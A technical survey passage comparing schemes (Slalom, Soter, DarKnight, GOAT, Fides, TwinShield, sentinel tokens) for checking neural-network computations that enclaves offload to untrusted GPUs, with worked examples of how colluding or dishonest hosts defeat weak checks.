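To remove the pattern, the enclave would have to store as many independent inputs as the operator has input values. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the stored input-output pairs would contain about 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as W.

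The enclave could instead replace its ten pairs before the attacker has seen 20 inferences. But computing ten new pairs for every 20 inferences takes about half as much work as running the layer in the enclave for all 20, and a better attack might need fewer observations.

For these simulations, Saini and colleagues drew the real activations from a normal distribution instead of taking them from a trained network. Activations in a real network are less random because similar inputs produce similar activations, which could make the challenges' subspace harder to isolate and slow the attack. But ReLU outputs are never negative, whereas a random combination of random inputs usually contains many negative numbers, so an attacker might recognise a challenge from those numbers alone. The algebra leaves little doubt that the weakness is real, but the simulations are weak evidence of how long an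 attack on a deployed system would take.

### What a sound scheme would need

The proof by Chung and colleagues requires the verifier to use each challenge only once, to draw it from the same distribution as the real input, and to keep the real input hidden from the worker. Soter reuses its ten pairs in every challenge and draws them at random instead of from realistic data. The attacker may also own the device and choose the inputs, which gives the attacker extra information about which activations are real.

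To match the distribution, the enclave could run sample inputs through the whole network in advance and store the activations at every layer. The samples would have to resemble the particular user's inputs. Even then, an attacker might want to change the result for only one person's photograph. If the activations reveal whose photograph it is, the attacker can change that result and leave all others alone, and no challenge made from other photographs will expose the change. A Freivalds check can detect it because it tests the result for that photograph itself.

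Chung and colleagues remove the need for matching samples by hiding the inputs with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a worker to compute on data without decrypting it. The encrypted real input x and the challenge, an encryption of zeros, then look alike even to a worker who knows x. The verifier has to check the worker's encrypted answer for the challenge against the encrypted answer it computed earlier. If it compared only the decrypted values, a worker who knows x could compute a function that is wrong only for x.

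Encryption also lets the verifier send several copies of the real input that look unrelated. The verifier sends t copies and t challenges in random order, and accepts only if all the challenge answers are correct and all the copies give the same answer. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker has to falsify the results for every copy and for none of the challenges. The chance of picking the right t items out of 2t is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose them, which is 1 in 20 for t = 3 and about 1 in 185,000 for t = 10. Reaching Slalom's bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ requires t = 22, so the worker would run the computation 44 times for each real input.

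The same argument applies to linear layers without this encryption if the enclave uses Slalom's random masks. The enclave prepares a spare mask r′ and the product r′W, then sends r′ as a challenge, which the GPU cannot distinguish from a masked input x + r. But the enclave must prepare a new pair (r′, r′W) for every copy and every challenge. Slalom uses a Freivalds check instead, so it needs only one masked copy of each input.

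Fresh pairs take a lot of work to prepare. To make one challenge for each linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the enclave must do as much multiplication as running those layers for one token. The stored inputs and outputs total about 2.6 million numbers, or 10 MB at four bytes each. Generating 1,000 tokens with a new set of challenges for each would use up about 10 GB of stored pairs, and an attacker who falsified one result would still go undetected half the time.

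Saini and colleagues measured how much time fresh randomness takes in a different system, which hides weights. The slow step is the same as in Soter, because the enclave has to multiply a new random vector by a weight matrix. For one large matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this took over 70 milliseconds, compared with 0.23 milliseconds for combining ten stored results. With a 128-token prompt, the time to the first generated token rose from 3.61 to 187 seconds.

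Their enclave code used a single thread, so a large modern enclave would be faster. A challenge scheme could also use fewer fresh vectors than a system that masks every token. If the enclave added only one challenge to the 128 tokens of the prompt, it would do a small fraction of this work. But if an attacker falsified the result for only one token, the enclave would catch it less than 1% of the time.

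### Sentinel tokens

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, later proposed a method for services that already hide the user's data from the provider. They insert a few extra tokens, called sentinel tokens, into the prompt. Someone the user trusts has computed the model's correct outputs for these tokens in advance. The privacy mechanism hides the whole prompt, so the provider can't tell which tokens are sentinels. The mechanism could be homomorphic encryption, or secure multi-party computation, which splits the data among several parties so that none of them can read it alone.

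The protocol has four steps:

1. The user picks a short sequence of sentinel tokens from a public list, usually three tokens long, and inserts them at random positions in the prompt.
2. The user changes the attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence each other. The sentinels can then influence one another but not the real tokens, and the real tokens cannot influence them.
3. The provider runs the model on the hidden prompt and returns the logits at every position. These are the scores that the model gives to each possible next token.
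4. The user compares the logits at the sentinel positions with the stored ones.

The changed mask keeps the sentinels' correct outputs the same in every prompt and prevents the sentinels from affecting the real answer. Three sentinels add only about 2% to the computation for a 128-token prompt. The provider can know the whole public list, because security depends on hiding which sequence the user picked and where it is. The user draws new sentinel positions for each generated token, because otherwise the provider would know that positions beyond the original prompt never contain a sentinel and could falsify the outputs there without being caught.

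The stored outputs can be used to detect even small changes to the model. Pal and colleagues measured the total difference between two sets of logits for models from the Llama and Qwen families. When they ran the same model with different batch sizes, rounding produced a difference of at most 10.91. Rounding the weights to 8 bits produced a difference of at least 3,499, and one step of further training on a single text sample produced at least 471. They suggest a tolerance of 15 to 20, which would accept the unmodified model and reject both changes. They varied the batch size but not the type of GPU, so a service with mixed hardware might need a larger tolerance.

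A provider that wants to use a cheaper model must therefore run the correct one at least on the sentinels. With n real tokens and three sentinels, a random guess has a 1 in 680 chance of finding all three positions when n = 14, and about a 1 in 177,000 chance when n = 100. These odds are somewhat worse for the user than the paper's rounded figures, but guessing is still a poor strategy for a provider that wants to skip most of the computation.

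The protocol is much weaker against a provider that skips or falsifies a single position. For a 100-token prompt, that position holds a real token 97% of the time, so the sentinel check passes. Pal and colleagues note that skipping one token saves the provider almost nothing. Sabotage is still a concern, because the logits at the last real position determine the next token of the answer. The privacy mechanism does make it harder for an attacker to choose a particular wrong token, since the attacker cannot read the prompt or the output.

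This weakness applies to privacy mechanisms that leave the positions of tokens visible as separate rows of data, as multi-party computation usually does. Pal and colleagues advise against using sentinels alone with such mechanisms and propose a second protocol that also marks the real tokens. The user picks one of 100 noise patterns at random and blends it into the numbers that represent each real token. After the provider runs the model, a small trained predictor estimates the pattern from the output at every position. A provider that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1% chance of success.

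On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the predictor recovered the pattern about 99% of the time, and the noise did not make the model worse at predicting text. But the user rejects the result if the predictor is wrong at any position. If the predictor's errors were independent, the user would reject about 63% of honest results for a 100-token prompt. Pal and colleagues got their best results by using the same pattern for every token, which may make errors occur together and so reduce false rejections.

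Recovering the pattern also does not prove that the output is correct. The predictor chooses the most likely of 100 patterns and may choose the same one after an attacker slightly changes the output at a real position, so the noise mainly helps detect skipped computation.

The checking takes very little time compared with the privacy mechanism. With two-party computation and a 128-token prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took about 22 seconds to generate each token. This was still about 15 times faster than zkLLM, a system that produces a cryptographic proof of the whole inference. Homomorphic encryption would be slower still. Pal and colleagues cite a system that needs about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, an older model with only 110 million parameters. Sentinel tokens therefore add little time for someone who already uses this kind of privacy mechanism, but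 adopting the mechanism just to use them would make inference much slower.

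## Computing the same thing more than once

Unlike a hidden challenge, a redundancy check tests the accelerator's work on the user's own input. A second processor repeats the computation, or carries out a related one. The enclave then checks whether the results agree, so it does not need the correct answer in advance.

### Two accelerators, one input

In the simplest version, the enclave sends the same activations to two GPUs and accepts the product only if both return the same numbers. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, the check takes 4,096 comparisons and no multiplications. The GPU work doubles, but the delay hardly changes if both GPUs run at once. The comparison again needs a tolerance for floating-point results.

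An exact comparison of two GPUs' results misses an error only when both return the same wrong answer. Independent hardware faults almost never cause this, but a bug in a shared driver or a corrupted weights file easily can. An attacker who controls both GPUs can also return the same false result from each. Most enclave designs assume that one attacker controls the whole host, so a second GPU in the same server gives no protection against that attacker.

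How well replication works depends on who runs the accelerators. If an attacker controls 10% of a large pool and the enclave picks two accelerators at random, the attacker controls both 1% of the time. If the enclave picks three, the attacker controls all of them 0.1% of the time. If one untrusted company runs the whole pool, adding more copies does not help.

### Recomputing a random sample

The enclave can also do the second computation itself, which removes the risk of collusion. To keep the benefit of offloading, it recomputes only a random fraction q of the steps. It must choose them after the GPU has returned its results. Each altered step then escapes with probability 1 − q, and tampering with m steps escapes with probability

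(1 − q)ᵐ.

| Share recomputed | One altered step escapes | A hundred altered steps all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 10³⁰ |

Sampling is weak against an attacker who needs to cheat only once, as is recomputing 1% of whole inferences. A single error during inference is often enough to change the output. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), flipping one high-order bit during a matrix product changed a medical language model's output for 85% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly.

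Sampling also takes more work than a precomputed Freivalds check. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, recomputing 10% of the products takes 1.7 million multiplications per product, averaged over all products. Two repetitions of the precomputed check take 16,384 per product and test every product. Recomputation makes more sense for steps that a Freivalds check does not cover, such as non-linear functions.

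Recomputation may also help with checking floating-point products. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out how NVIDIA's matrix units round and in what order they add, and reproduces their products exactly on an ordinary processor. The results matched in every case tested, across three generations of GPU and three number formats. An enclave using this method could test sampled products for exact equality, and so catch small errors that pass a check with a tolerance. It would still have to recompute each sampled product in full.

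Because recomputation is slow, a designer may let the network continue while the enclave checks earlier steps. This is safe if the enclave holds back the final answer until all the checks have finished. If it releases the answer sooner, a check may fail after the user has read the answer or a program has acted on it, even though the answer may be false. That no longer meets Tramèr and Boneh's definition of integrity. However, holding back the answer prevents a chatbot from showing its text as it writes.

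### Sampling during training

Delayed checks cause less trouble in training, because nobody needs to use the model until training ends. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, built a system around this fact, and they published a revised version as *GINN* (2022). Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the GPU runs a batch of examples through the network and computes gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should change. The two systems handle a step as follows:

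1. The enclave chooses the batch and supplies the seeds for all random choices.
2. The GPU computes the gradients and returns them.
3. The enclave clips the gradients, which means that it cuts any value outside a narrow range back to the limit. It then updates the weights and saves an authenticated snapshot.
4. With a fixed probability, the enclave adds the step to a queue. It later reloads the earlier snapshot, repeats the step, and compares the gradients.

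At the end, the enclave signs the model only if it has found no violation.

Clipping each gradient limits how much an attacker can change the model in a step the enclave doesn't check. Without clipping, an attacker could replace the entire model in the last step, and an enclave that checked a random 10% of steps would miss this nine times out of ten. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the clipping limit was 0.0005 and the learning rate, which scales each update, started at 0.1. At that rate, one gradient could move a weight by at most 0.00005, not counting momentum, which carries earlier updates forward. In runs without an attack, clipping hardly changed the model's accuracy when the learning rate was suitable.

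Clipping forces an attacker to alter many steps, though it does not prevent the attack. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tried to plant backdoors, which make a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Many of these attacks succeeded when there were no checks. The researchers counted the altered steps and calculated how often the enclave would have to check to catch the attacker 99.9% of the time. They reported that training with checks at those rates is 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the enclave.

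The simulated attackers added mislabelled images to the batch and returned the resulting gradients. An attacker who controls the GPU can return any gradients, and could change every weight by as much as clipping allows in the direction that most helps the attack. Such an attack might need far fewer steps, so the tests probably underestimate how often the enclave needs to check.

One example in GOAT is also easy to misread. It describes an attacker who alters five steps in every 100,000, and gives a detection probability above 99.9% if the enclave checks about 10% of steps. By the paper's formula, the enclave must check about 138,000 steps to reach that probability. At a 10% checking rate, training would have to last about 1.4 million steps, and the attacker would alter about 69 of them. An attacker who altered only five steps in total would escape detection 59% of the time.

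During training, the enclave can use clipping to limit the effect of each of many thousands of small steps. Inference has no good equivalent, because a single inference may involve only a few dozen layers, and a wrong result in one of them can change the answer.

### One spare result for several inputs

Replication needs one extra product for every input. *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) spreads this extra work over several inputs and also hides the inputs from the GPUs. The enclave combines K inputs and one random noise vector r into K + 2 different weighted sums, using secret random coefficients. It sends each sum to a different GPU, which multiplies it by W.

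Multiplication by W is linear, so each result is a weighted sum of the K correct outputs and rW, with the same weights that were used to combine the inputs and r. The results give K + 2 equations in K + 1 unknowns. The enclave solves for the unknowns with K + 1 of the equations and uses the last one to test whether the results are consistent.

The smallest case has one input and three GPUs. Take W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] again, with x = (1, 2) and r = (2, 1). To keep the numbers simple, suppose the enclave sends x + r, x + 2r and x + 3r:

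| GPU | Combination | Input it receives | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + r | (3, 3) | y₁ = (36, 42) |
| 2 | x + 2r | (5, 4) | y₂ = (53, 62) |
| 3 | x + 3r | (7, 5) | y₃ = (70, 82) |

The enclave recovers xW as 2y₁ − y₂ = (19, 22). Since (x + r) − 2(x + 2r) + (x + 3r) = 0, the results must satisfy

y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ = 0,

and they do. If GPU 2 returns (53, 63) instead, the left side becomes (0, −2) and the enclave rejects the batch. All three coefficients in the test are non-zero, so an error from a single GPU can never cancel. With exact arithmetic, the test catches one wrong GPU every time.

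With K = 3, the GPUs compute five products for three inputs. One of the two extra products is used to hide the inputs and the other to check integrity. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the enclave needs only about 12,300 multiplications per input to make the additional combination and test the results, slightly fewer than two repetitions of the precomputed Freivalds check require.

For VGG16 inference with both hiding and checking, Hashemi and colleagues measured DarKnight at about 13 times the speed of an SGX enclave working alone and 1.45 times the speed of Slalom with the same two protections. Without the integrity check, DarKnight was 15 times as fast as the enclave. Part of the difference arises because the extra combination used for checking takes up enclave memory, which forced them to reduce K from four to three.

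DarKnight needs none of Slalom's preparation, which makes it attractive for training. Hashemi and colleagues report training speedups averaging 6.5 times, but they ran those tests with K = 2 on three GPUs. Hiding two inputs takes three combinations, which left no spare result for an integrity check, so the reported speedups do not include one.

### Colluding GPUs

Two GPUs can return wrong results that pass the test if they have its coefficients. In the example, GPU 1 adds (0, 2) to its result and GPU 2 adds (0, 1). The enclave receives (36, 44), (53, 63) and (70, 82). Since 44 − 2 × 63 + 82 = 0, the test still gives zero, and the enclave accepts (19, 25) instead of the correct (19, 22).

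Hashemi and colleagues state that DarKnight detects tampering even if all but one of the GPUs return wrong results. In an earlier version of the work, Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2020) claimed only that DarKnight detects a single faulty computation, or several from GPUs that do not collude. The later paper gives no proof of the stronger claim, but Freivalds' argument supports it if the honest GPU's input and coefficients stay secret.

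Suppose four of five GPUs collude. The enclave chose the coefficients of the fifth combination at random, so the colluding GPUs cannot tell how much weight each of their results will have in the test. DarKnight computes modulo the prime p = 2²⁵ − 39, so whatever errors they choose will cancel with probability at most 1/p, or about 1 in 34 million. This bound does not apply to the 2020 version, because it used floating-point numbers and accepted mismatches below a threshold.

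The condition fails if one attacker can see all the inputs. The inputs satisfy the same relation that the enclave tests in the results, as in (3, 3) − 2 × (5, 4) + (7, 5) = (0, 0). An attacker who holds all K + 2 inputs can therefore solve for the test's coefficients and choose errors that cancel. Anyone who controls the host of a server with five ordinary GPUs can do this, even though the enclave never reveals the coefficients.

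DarKnight is designed for a cloud where an attacker controls some machines but not all. Hashemi and colleagues suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different companies to make collusion harder, but the data has to return to the enclave after every layer. If each round trip took 10 milliseconds, the round trips for a 50-layer network would take half a second. The enclave also needs at least K + M + 1 GPUs to hide the inputs from M colluding GPUs and still have a spare result.

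### The same wrong weights on every GPU

Suppose nobody tampers with individual results, but all three GPUs in the example have loaded the weights [[5, 6], [7, 9]], with 9 in place of 8. They return (36, 45), (53, 66) and (70, 87). The test passes because 45 − 2 × 66 + 87 = 0, so the enclave accepts the incorrect result (19, 24).

The GPUs can pass this test with any matrix substituted for W, as long as they use the same one for every input. The enclave checks only whether the results have the same linear relation as the inputs, and every linear function preserves that relation. Because the enclave never uses W in the test, the test needs no preparation, but it also cannot show whether the GPUs used the right matrix.

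The all-but-one claim is compatible with this limit. If four GPUs used the wrong weights and the fifth used the right ones, their results would almost certainly conflict. But a provider who wants to save money would put the cheaper model on all five, and the results would not conflict, even if the GPUs did not communicate or have access to any coefficients. Distributing a corrupted copy of the weights to every machine would have the same effect.

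The enclave can detect substituted weights if it has information that depends on the correct W. DarKnight's enclave already recovers rW while decoding, then discards it. In the example, rW is y₂ − y₁, which should be (17, 20) but comes out as (17, 21) with the wrong weights. An enclave that had computed rW in advance would detect the difference. Computing rW in advance for every batch would bring back Slalom's preparation work, but an occasional test with a fresh r would expose a permanent substitution. Alternatively, the enclave can check every batch with a Freivalds check that uses a stored Ws.

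### Finding the faulty GPU

A failed consistency test does not identify the GPU at fault. If the test gives (0, −2), GPU 2 may have returned a value that is too large by 1, or either of the other GPUs may have returned a value that is too small by 2. The enclave can reject the batch, but it cannot determine which GPU to stop using. Hashemi and colleagues mention repeating the work on another GPU as a possible response but do not include it in their design.

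One more combination, x + 4r, makes it possible to locate a single error. The enclave then has two tests, and an error e produces a different pattern for each GPU:

| GPU at fault | y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ | y₂ − 2y₃ + y₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | 0 |
| 2 | −2e | e |
| 3 | e | −2e |
| 4 | 0 | e |

Once the enclave knows which result is wrong, it can solve for the output using the others. In coding theory, correcting t arbitrary errors takes at least 2t spare results. Plain replication follows the same rule, since two copies can reveal an error but correcting it by majority vote takes three.

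Identification fails if more GPUs cheat than the design allows for. If GPU 1 adds −2e and GPU 4 adds e, the pattern matches an error by GPU 2, so the enclave would wrongly identify GPU 2 as the culprit and accept a wrong output as corrected. The enclave could avoid this by running a Freivalds check on each GPU's result separately, which identifies every culprit regardless of how many collude, but it would then have little need for the redundant product.

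### A smaller model as a second opinion

Some designs replace the second computation with a cheaper approximation. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) describes Fides, a system for image classifiers that run on other people's servers. The full model runs outside the server's enclave, and a smaller verification model runs inside it. The verification model is distilled, meaning that its developers trained it to imitate the full model's outputs. In one pair, the full model has 66.7 million weights and the verification model has 5.3 million.

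The server sends both models' outputs to the user's device, which runs a third, very small network to decide whether the difference between them looks like an attack. Comparing the two chosen labels is not enough, because honest models often disagree. A fixed limit on the difference would not work well either, because an attack pushes the outputs apart when the models would normally agree but often brings them closer together when they would normally disagree. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the detector against another network that learned to forge plausible wrong outputs.

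Across all models, datasets and attacks, the detector was right about 91% of the time. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, its accuracy against the more careful attacks was only 76% to 79%. Both missed attacks and false alarms lower accuracy, and guessing would score about 50% if half the test cases were attacks. In one of the more careful attacks, the server changes the probabilities just enough to change the top answer. If the full model gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 and "cat" 0.30, the server sets both to about 0.45, with "cat" slightly ahead.

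An attacker can also exploit the verification model's mistakes. On ImageNet, this model chose the wrong label for 28% to 30% of images. If it mistakes a dog for a cat, the attacker can make the full model return "cat" as well, so that the two outputs agree. The attacker cannot see inside the enclave but knows how the defence works, and may be able to train a similar model to predict these mistakes.

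Fides might also fail to detect a provider that secretly runs a smaller model to save money. If that model were as small as the verification model, its outputs could be very close to the verification model's, perhaps closer than those of the genuine full model. The published tests cover altered outputs, altered images and backdoors, but not this substitution.

Kumar and colleagues found Fides 4.8 to 26.4 times faster than checking every matrix product with Freivalds' algorithm. However, their figures imply that for at least one network the Freivalds checks took longer than running the whole model in the enclave, whereas Tramèr and Boneh found checking much faster than running the model. Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the gap to running the checks one after another. The gap would probably be much smaller with a well-optimised Freivalds check, which would also catch the altered products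 that Fides can miss.

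## Verifying results while the weights stay hidden

An enclave can verify a product without revealing the real weights W to the accelerator. Suppose the GPU holds only masked weights V, made from W with a secret. The enclave can test the GPU's answer with a check vector s and the stored product Vs, then remove the mask from it. Both s and Vs stay in the enclave, so the check reveals nothing new to the GPU.

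As an example, let W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] again. A secret mask swaps the columns, then multiplies the new first column by 2 and the new second by 3, which gives V = [[12, 15], [16, 21]].

1. During setup, the enclave stores s = (3, 10) and Vs = (186, 258).
2. It sends the GPU the activations x = (1, 2).
3. The GPU returns y′ = xV = (44, 57).
4. The enclave computes y′·s = 132 + 570 = 702 and x·(Vs) = 186 + 516 = 702. They agree, so it accepts.
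5. It divides 44 by 2 and 57 by 3, swaps the results back, and gets (19, 22), which is xW.

If the GPU had returned (44, 60), y′·s would have been 732 and the enclave would have stopped before removing the mask.

Freivalds' proof holds for any matrix and assumes the attacker knows it, so the soundness error is the same with V as with W. Step 5 needs no check because it runs in protected memory. The enclave can also hide its input by sending x + r. It then checks the answer against (x + r)·(Vs) and subtracts a precomputed rV before removing the mask on the weights.

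### Checking without the weights in the enclave

The model owner can do all the preparation on its own machines. It computes V and Vs, sends V to the GPU, and seals s, Vs and the unmasking secret, encrypting them so that only the attested enclave can open them. The enclave then never needs W for the check. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, the swap-and-scale mask requires storing only 4,096 scaling factors and the column order in addition to the check values.

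Soter does this differently. The enclave on the customer's device downloads the encrypted model, decrypts it layer by layer, and masks the weights there.

With sealed values, the enclave relies on the owner to compute Vs from the promised model. This reliance is reasonable when the owner wants protection from the customer. A customer who doubts the owner would also need a commitment to the weights and evidence that Vs matches it.

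### The check does not make the mask secure

The check would also work with V = W, so passing it is no evidence that the weights are secret. The mask in the example is weak. The first column of V is (12, 16), a multiple of (6, 8), so the GPU's operator learns every column of W up to a factor. Scaling modulo Slalom's prime would hardly help, because an attacker could try all 16.8 million factors and look for one that makes every weight in the column small.

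Shen and colleagues use an even simpler mask in Soter. They multiply all the weights of an operator by one secret number, which they call a blinding coin. With a coin of 3, W becomes [[15, 18], [21, 24]]. The ratio between any two weights of the operator stays visible, so 15/18 is still 5/6. The missing factor often matters little, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs without biases, someone who used the masked weights with positive coins would get final scores that are all scaled by the same factor, so the top answer would not change. If the network has biases, they would have to work out about one unknown number per layer.

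Shen and colleagues aim for semantic security, meaning that an attacker should learn nothing significant about the weights. Soter replaces each coin after n² inferences, where n is the size of the operator's matrix, but a new coin only rescales the weights, for example from 3W to 4W, and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Most of the protection must therefore come from the operators that Soter keeps in the enclave, which are roughly a fifth of the suitable ones plus the first two. In tests with model-stealing attacks, Soter protected models about as well as running everything in the enclave, but that result may not hold against an attacker who first works out the missing factors.

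Soter does prevent one leak of the coins. Suppose the GPU returns (57, 66), which is 3 × (19, 22), and the enclave divides by 3, applies ReLU and sends (19, 22) back for the next operator. The attacker can divide 57 by 19 to recover the coin, 3. Soter prevents this by giving the enclave's operators coins too. With a coin of 5, the enclave sends (95, 110), and the attacker learns only the ratio 5/3.

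An engineer could replace Soter's challenges with a Freivalds check on the same masked operators. This would remove the weakness of Soter's fixed basis, which lets an attacker recognise the challenges, but the ratios between weights would remain just as visible.

The enclave can hide the weights W completely by giving the accelerator V = W + R modulo p, where R is uniformly random. But to recover xW from xV, the enclave must subtract xR, which takes as much work to compute as xW and so defeats the purpose of offloading. Practical masks therefore have some structure that makes them easy to remove, and attackers look for that structure.

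A second GPU could compute xR instead, as long as it never shares data with the first. The enclave would check both answers using stored values of Vs and Rs. It would also have to hide the activations, because a GPU with enough pairs of a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for W, however well V hides it.

### What existing systems hide and verify

Slalom and DarKnight verify results and can hide inputs, but both give the GPU the real weights. Tramèr and Boneh state this and note that private training might require more.

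Like Slalom, Xue and colleagues' TwinShield masks the user's data but exposes the model's weights to the GPU, which computes (X + R)W with W in the clear. TwinShield offloads more of a transformer than Slalom does. The paper claims to protect the model as well as the data, but it defines the model's privacy only against the client, who should learn no more about the model than its answers reveal.

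Its main addition is a way to hide both factors of the attention product QKᵀ. The enclave adds random masks to Q and K, appends scaled copies of the masks as extra rows, and shuffles the rows. For single numbers, take Q = 3 and K = 5 with masks 2 and 4, which the enclave scales by 10 and 7. The GPU receives 5 and 20 on one side and 9 and 28 on the other, and returns the four products 45, 140, 180 and 560. The enclave then computes

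45 − 140/7 − 180/10 + 560/70 = 15,

which is QK. The GPU does four times as many multiplications as for the plain product.

Xue and colleagues measure the strength of this mask by counting the ways to arrange the shuffled rows, which gives more than 13,000 bits of security for 128 tokens. But an attacker can take two rows at a time, guess the scale and subtract, without guessing the whole arrangement. The attacker can recognize the right guess because it leaves a row of Q, whose entries are all small, rather than numbers spread over the whole field. With 256 rows and an 8-bit scale, the attacker has only about 17 million guesses to try.

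TwinShield's check, U-Verify, has the GPU do part of the verification. The enclave adds a row to Q that is a secret random combination of the other rows, and the GPU multiplies the extended Q by Kᵀ. The enclave then tests whether the same combination of the other returned rows equals the returned extra row. The check takes two vector-matrix products instead of the three in a Freivalds check, and Xue and colleagues measured about 33% less delay.

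The saving weakens the guarantee, because the enclave no longer computes the reference value itself. The test passes if the GPU multiplies every row by some other matrix, doubles every number it returns, or returns only zeros, because the extra row still matches the others. Xue and colleagues argue that the masks defeat such scaling, but their recovery formula only scales and adds the returned blocks. In the example, doubling all four products gives 90 − 40 − 36 + 16 = 30, twice the right answer, and the extra row doubles as well, so the test still passes. The test is much stronger for layers with fixed weights, because the enclave subtracts a product RW that it computed beforehand, and a GPU using other weights cannot match it.

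For softmax, TwinShield sends the GPU x − r and multiplies the returned exponential by a prepared eʳ. It checks the results with a product of powers, much as VeriAttn later did. To limit the work of computing the powers, Xue and colleagues suggest coefficients below 3, so each is 1 or 2. An attacker who doubles one exponential and halves another then passes the check whenever the two coefficients are equal, about half the time. The paper gives a much smaller chance of passing for an attacker who changes one value and has to adjust the reference value to match.

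With verification, TwinShield ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in 18.6 seconds, compared with 113.4 seconds in the enclave alone. These times exclude preparation. In a test with 256 tokens, the enclave took 5.8 milliseconds to prepare the masks for softmax, which must be new each time, and the online steps took 1.2 milliseconds.

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) protects language models on consumer devices by keeping the most sensitive weights in an SGX enclave: the attention projections, the feed-forward layers and the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added in fine-tuning. The system masks data in transit with a one-time pad and slightly perturbs the model's output scores, but it does not check what the GPU returns. The assumed attacker is a user who queries the model, not someone who controls the GPU.

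The SecureInfer paper is inconsistent about which operations run in the enclave and which run on the GPU. According to its abstract, the enclave runs the non-linear layers and sends the other matrix products to the GPU in encrypted form. In its table of components, the GPU runs the non-linear functions SiLU and ReLU, and the enclave computes every listed matrix product. Nayan and colleagues report that SecureInfer was 4.7 times faster than the enclave alone on a four-layer version of Llama 2. That speedup is hard to explain if the table is right, because the enclave would do nearly all the arithmetic.

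Another test used a black-box attack, which trains a copy of the model on its answers. With the defences, the share of tokens on which the copy agreed with the original fell from 83% to 56%. This attack doesn't access the inside of the device, so the perturbed scores probably explain the drop, and the result is little evidence that the enclave partition is effective.

| System | Inputs hidden from the GPU | Weights hidden from the GPU | Results verified | Basis of the guarantee |
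|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Yes, as an option | No | Linear layers | Freivalds' bound and one-time masks |
| DarKnight | Yes, if few enough GPUs collude | No | Agreement between GPUs, not the identity of W | At least one honest GPU whose data stays secret |
| Soter | Only scaled | Only scaled, apart from operators kept in the enclave | By challenges | Challenges that look like real inputs, which they do not |
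| TwinShield | Masked, but weakly in attention | No | Fixed-weight layers; attention only weakly | Masks and a reference value from the GPU |
| SecureInfer | Masked in transit | Those kept in the enclave | No | Enclave isolation |
| VeriAttn | No | No | Attention, within a tolerance | Secret random vectors |
| Freivalds check on masked weights | As an option | As well as the mask allows | Linear layers | Freivalds' bound for results, a separate argument for the mask |

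### How false results can expose weights

Verifying results also helps keep the weights secret, because an attacker who can return false results can choose the inputs to the enclave's next computation. Suppose the enclave keeps one layer to itself, with W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and sends that layer's output to the GPU for the next step. Instead of the layer's true input, the GPU returns (1, 0). The enclave multiplies this by W and sends out (5, 6), the first row of the secret matrix. A second false result, (0, 1), exposes the second row. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 false results are enough to copy the whole matrix. If the enclave scales its messages by secret numbers, as Soter's does, the attacker still gets the rows, but scaled by an unknown factor.

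With a sound check, the enclave rejects (1, 0) before multiplying anything, so the attacker can only watch honest runs. The attacker could still work out the matrix from 4,096 independent honest inputs and their outputs, but real activations resemble each other, so collecting that many independent ones could take far more than 4,096 runs. Limiting the attacker to honest runs matters more when the enclave keeps several layers with ReLUs between them, because an attacker who can freely choose the inputs to those layers can change one number at a time and see exactly where a ReLU switches on. Someone who owns the device can still choose what goes into the network, but earlier layers limit what reaches the layers in the enclave.

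This makes the weakness in Soter's challenges more serious. An attacker who gets false activations past them can probe the operators that Soter protects inside the enclave.

Slalom's one-time masks block this route for data the enclave sends to the GPU, because they hide that data regardless of what the GPU returned earlier. But false results could still change the final answer, and in Soter's setting the attacker may own the device and read that answer. So an enclave that hides weights from its user needs to check the GPU's results even if it masks every message.

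### What an abort reveals

When the enclave stops, the attacker learns that a check failed. In exact arithmetic this reveals almost nothing, because the attacker can already predict the outcome. The GPU has the input it received and the matrix V, so the attacker can work out whether the GPU's answer was right, and the check accepts every right answer and rejects almost every wrong one. Neither W nor the user's input affects the outcome. The attacker can learn a little about s, but the union bound for the precomputed check already accounts for that.

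An abort reveals information when it depends on a secret that the attacker cannot otherwise work out. Suppose an enclave divides the result by a secret scale of 4 before comparing it with the expected value, with a tolerance of 0.01. An error of 0.03 shrinks to 0.0075 and passes, while an error of 0.05 shrinks to 0.0125 and fails. An attacker who knows the tolerance and finds that the limit is 0.04 can divide the limit by the tolerance to get the scale. About ten attempts would give the scale to two or three digits.

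The enclave can avoid this by testing the masked result with a tolerance that does not depend on the mask, as in the example at the start of this section. The order of unmasking and checking matters much less in exact arithmetic. Slalom's enclave subtracts the input mask before running the Freivalds check, which is safe because no error is small enough to pass.

A missing check can cause a similar leak. If the enclave accepts a false result and aborts only later, when some number goes out of range, the timing of the abort depends on hidden activations. The attacker can add larger and larger errors to one value and learn how far it was from the limit.

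Existing designs handle aborts in different ways:

- **Slalom** uses each input mask only once, and its exact check leaves little for an abort to reveal.
- **TwinShield** also uses its masks and check coefficients once. Xue and colleagues introduce this against replay attacks, but it also stops an attacker from combining many aborts to find one secret.
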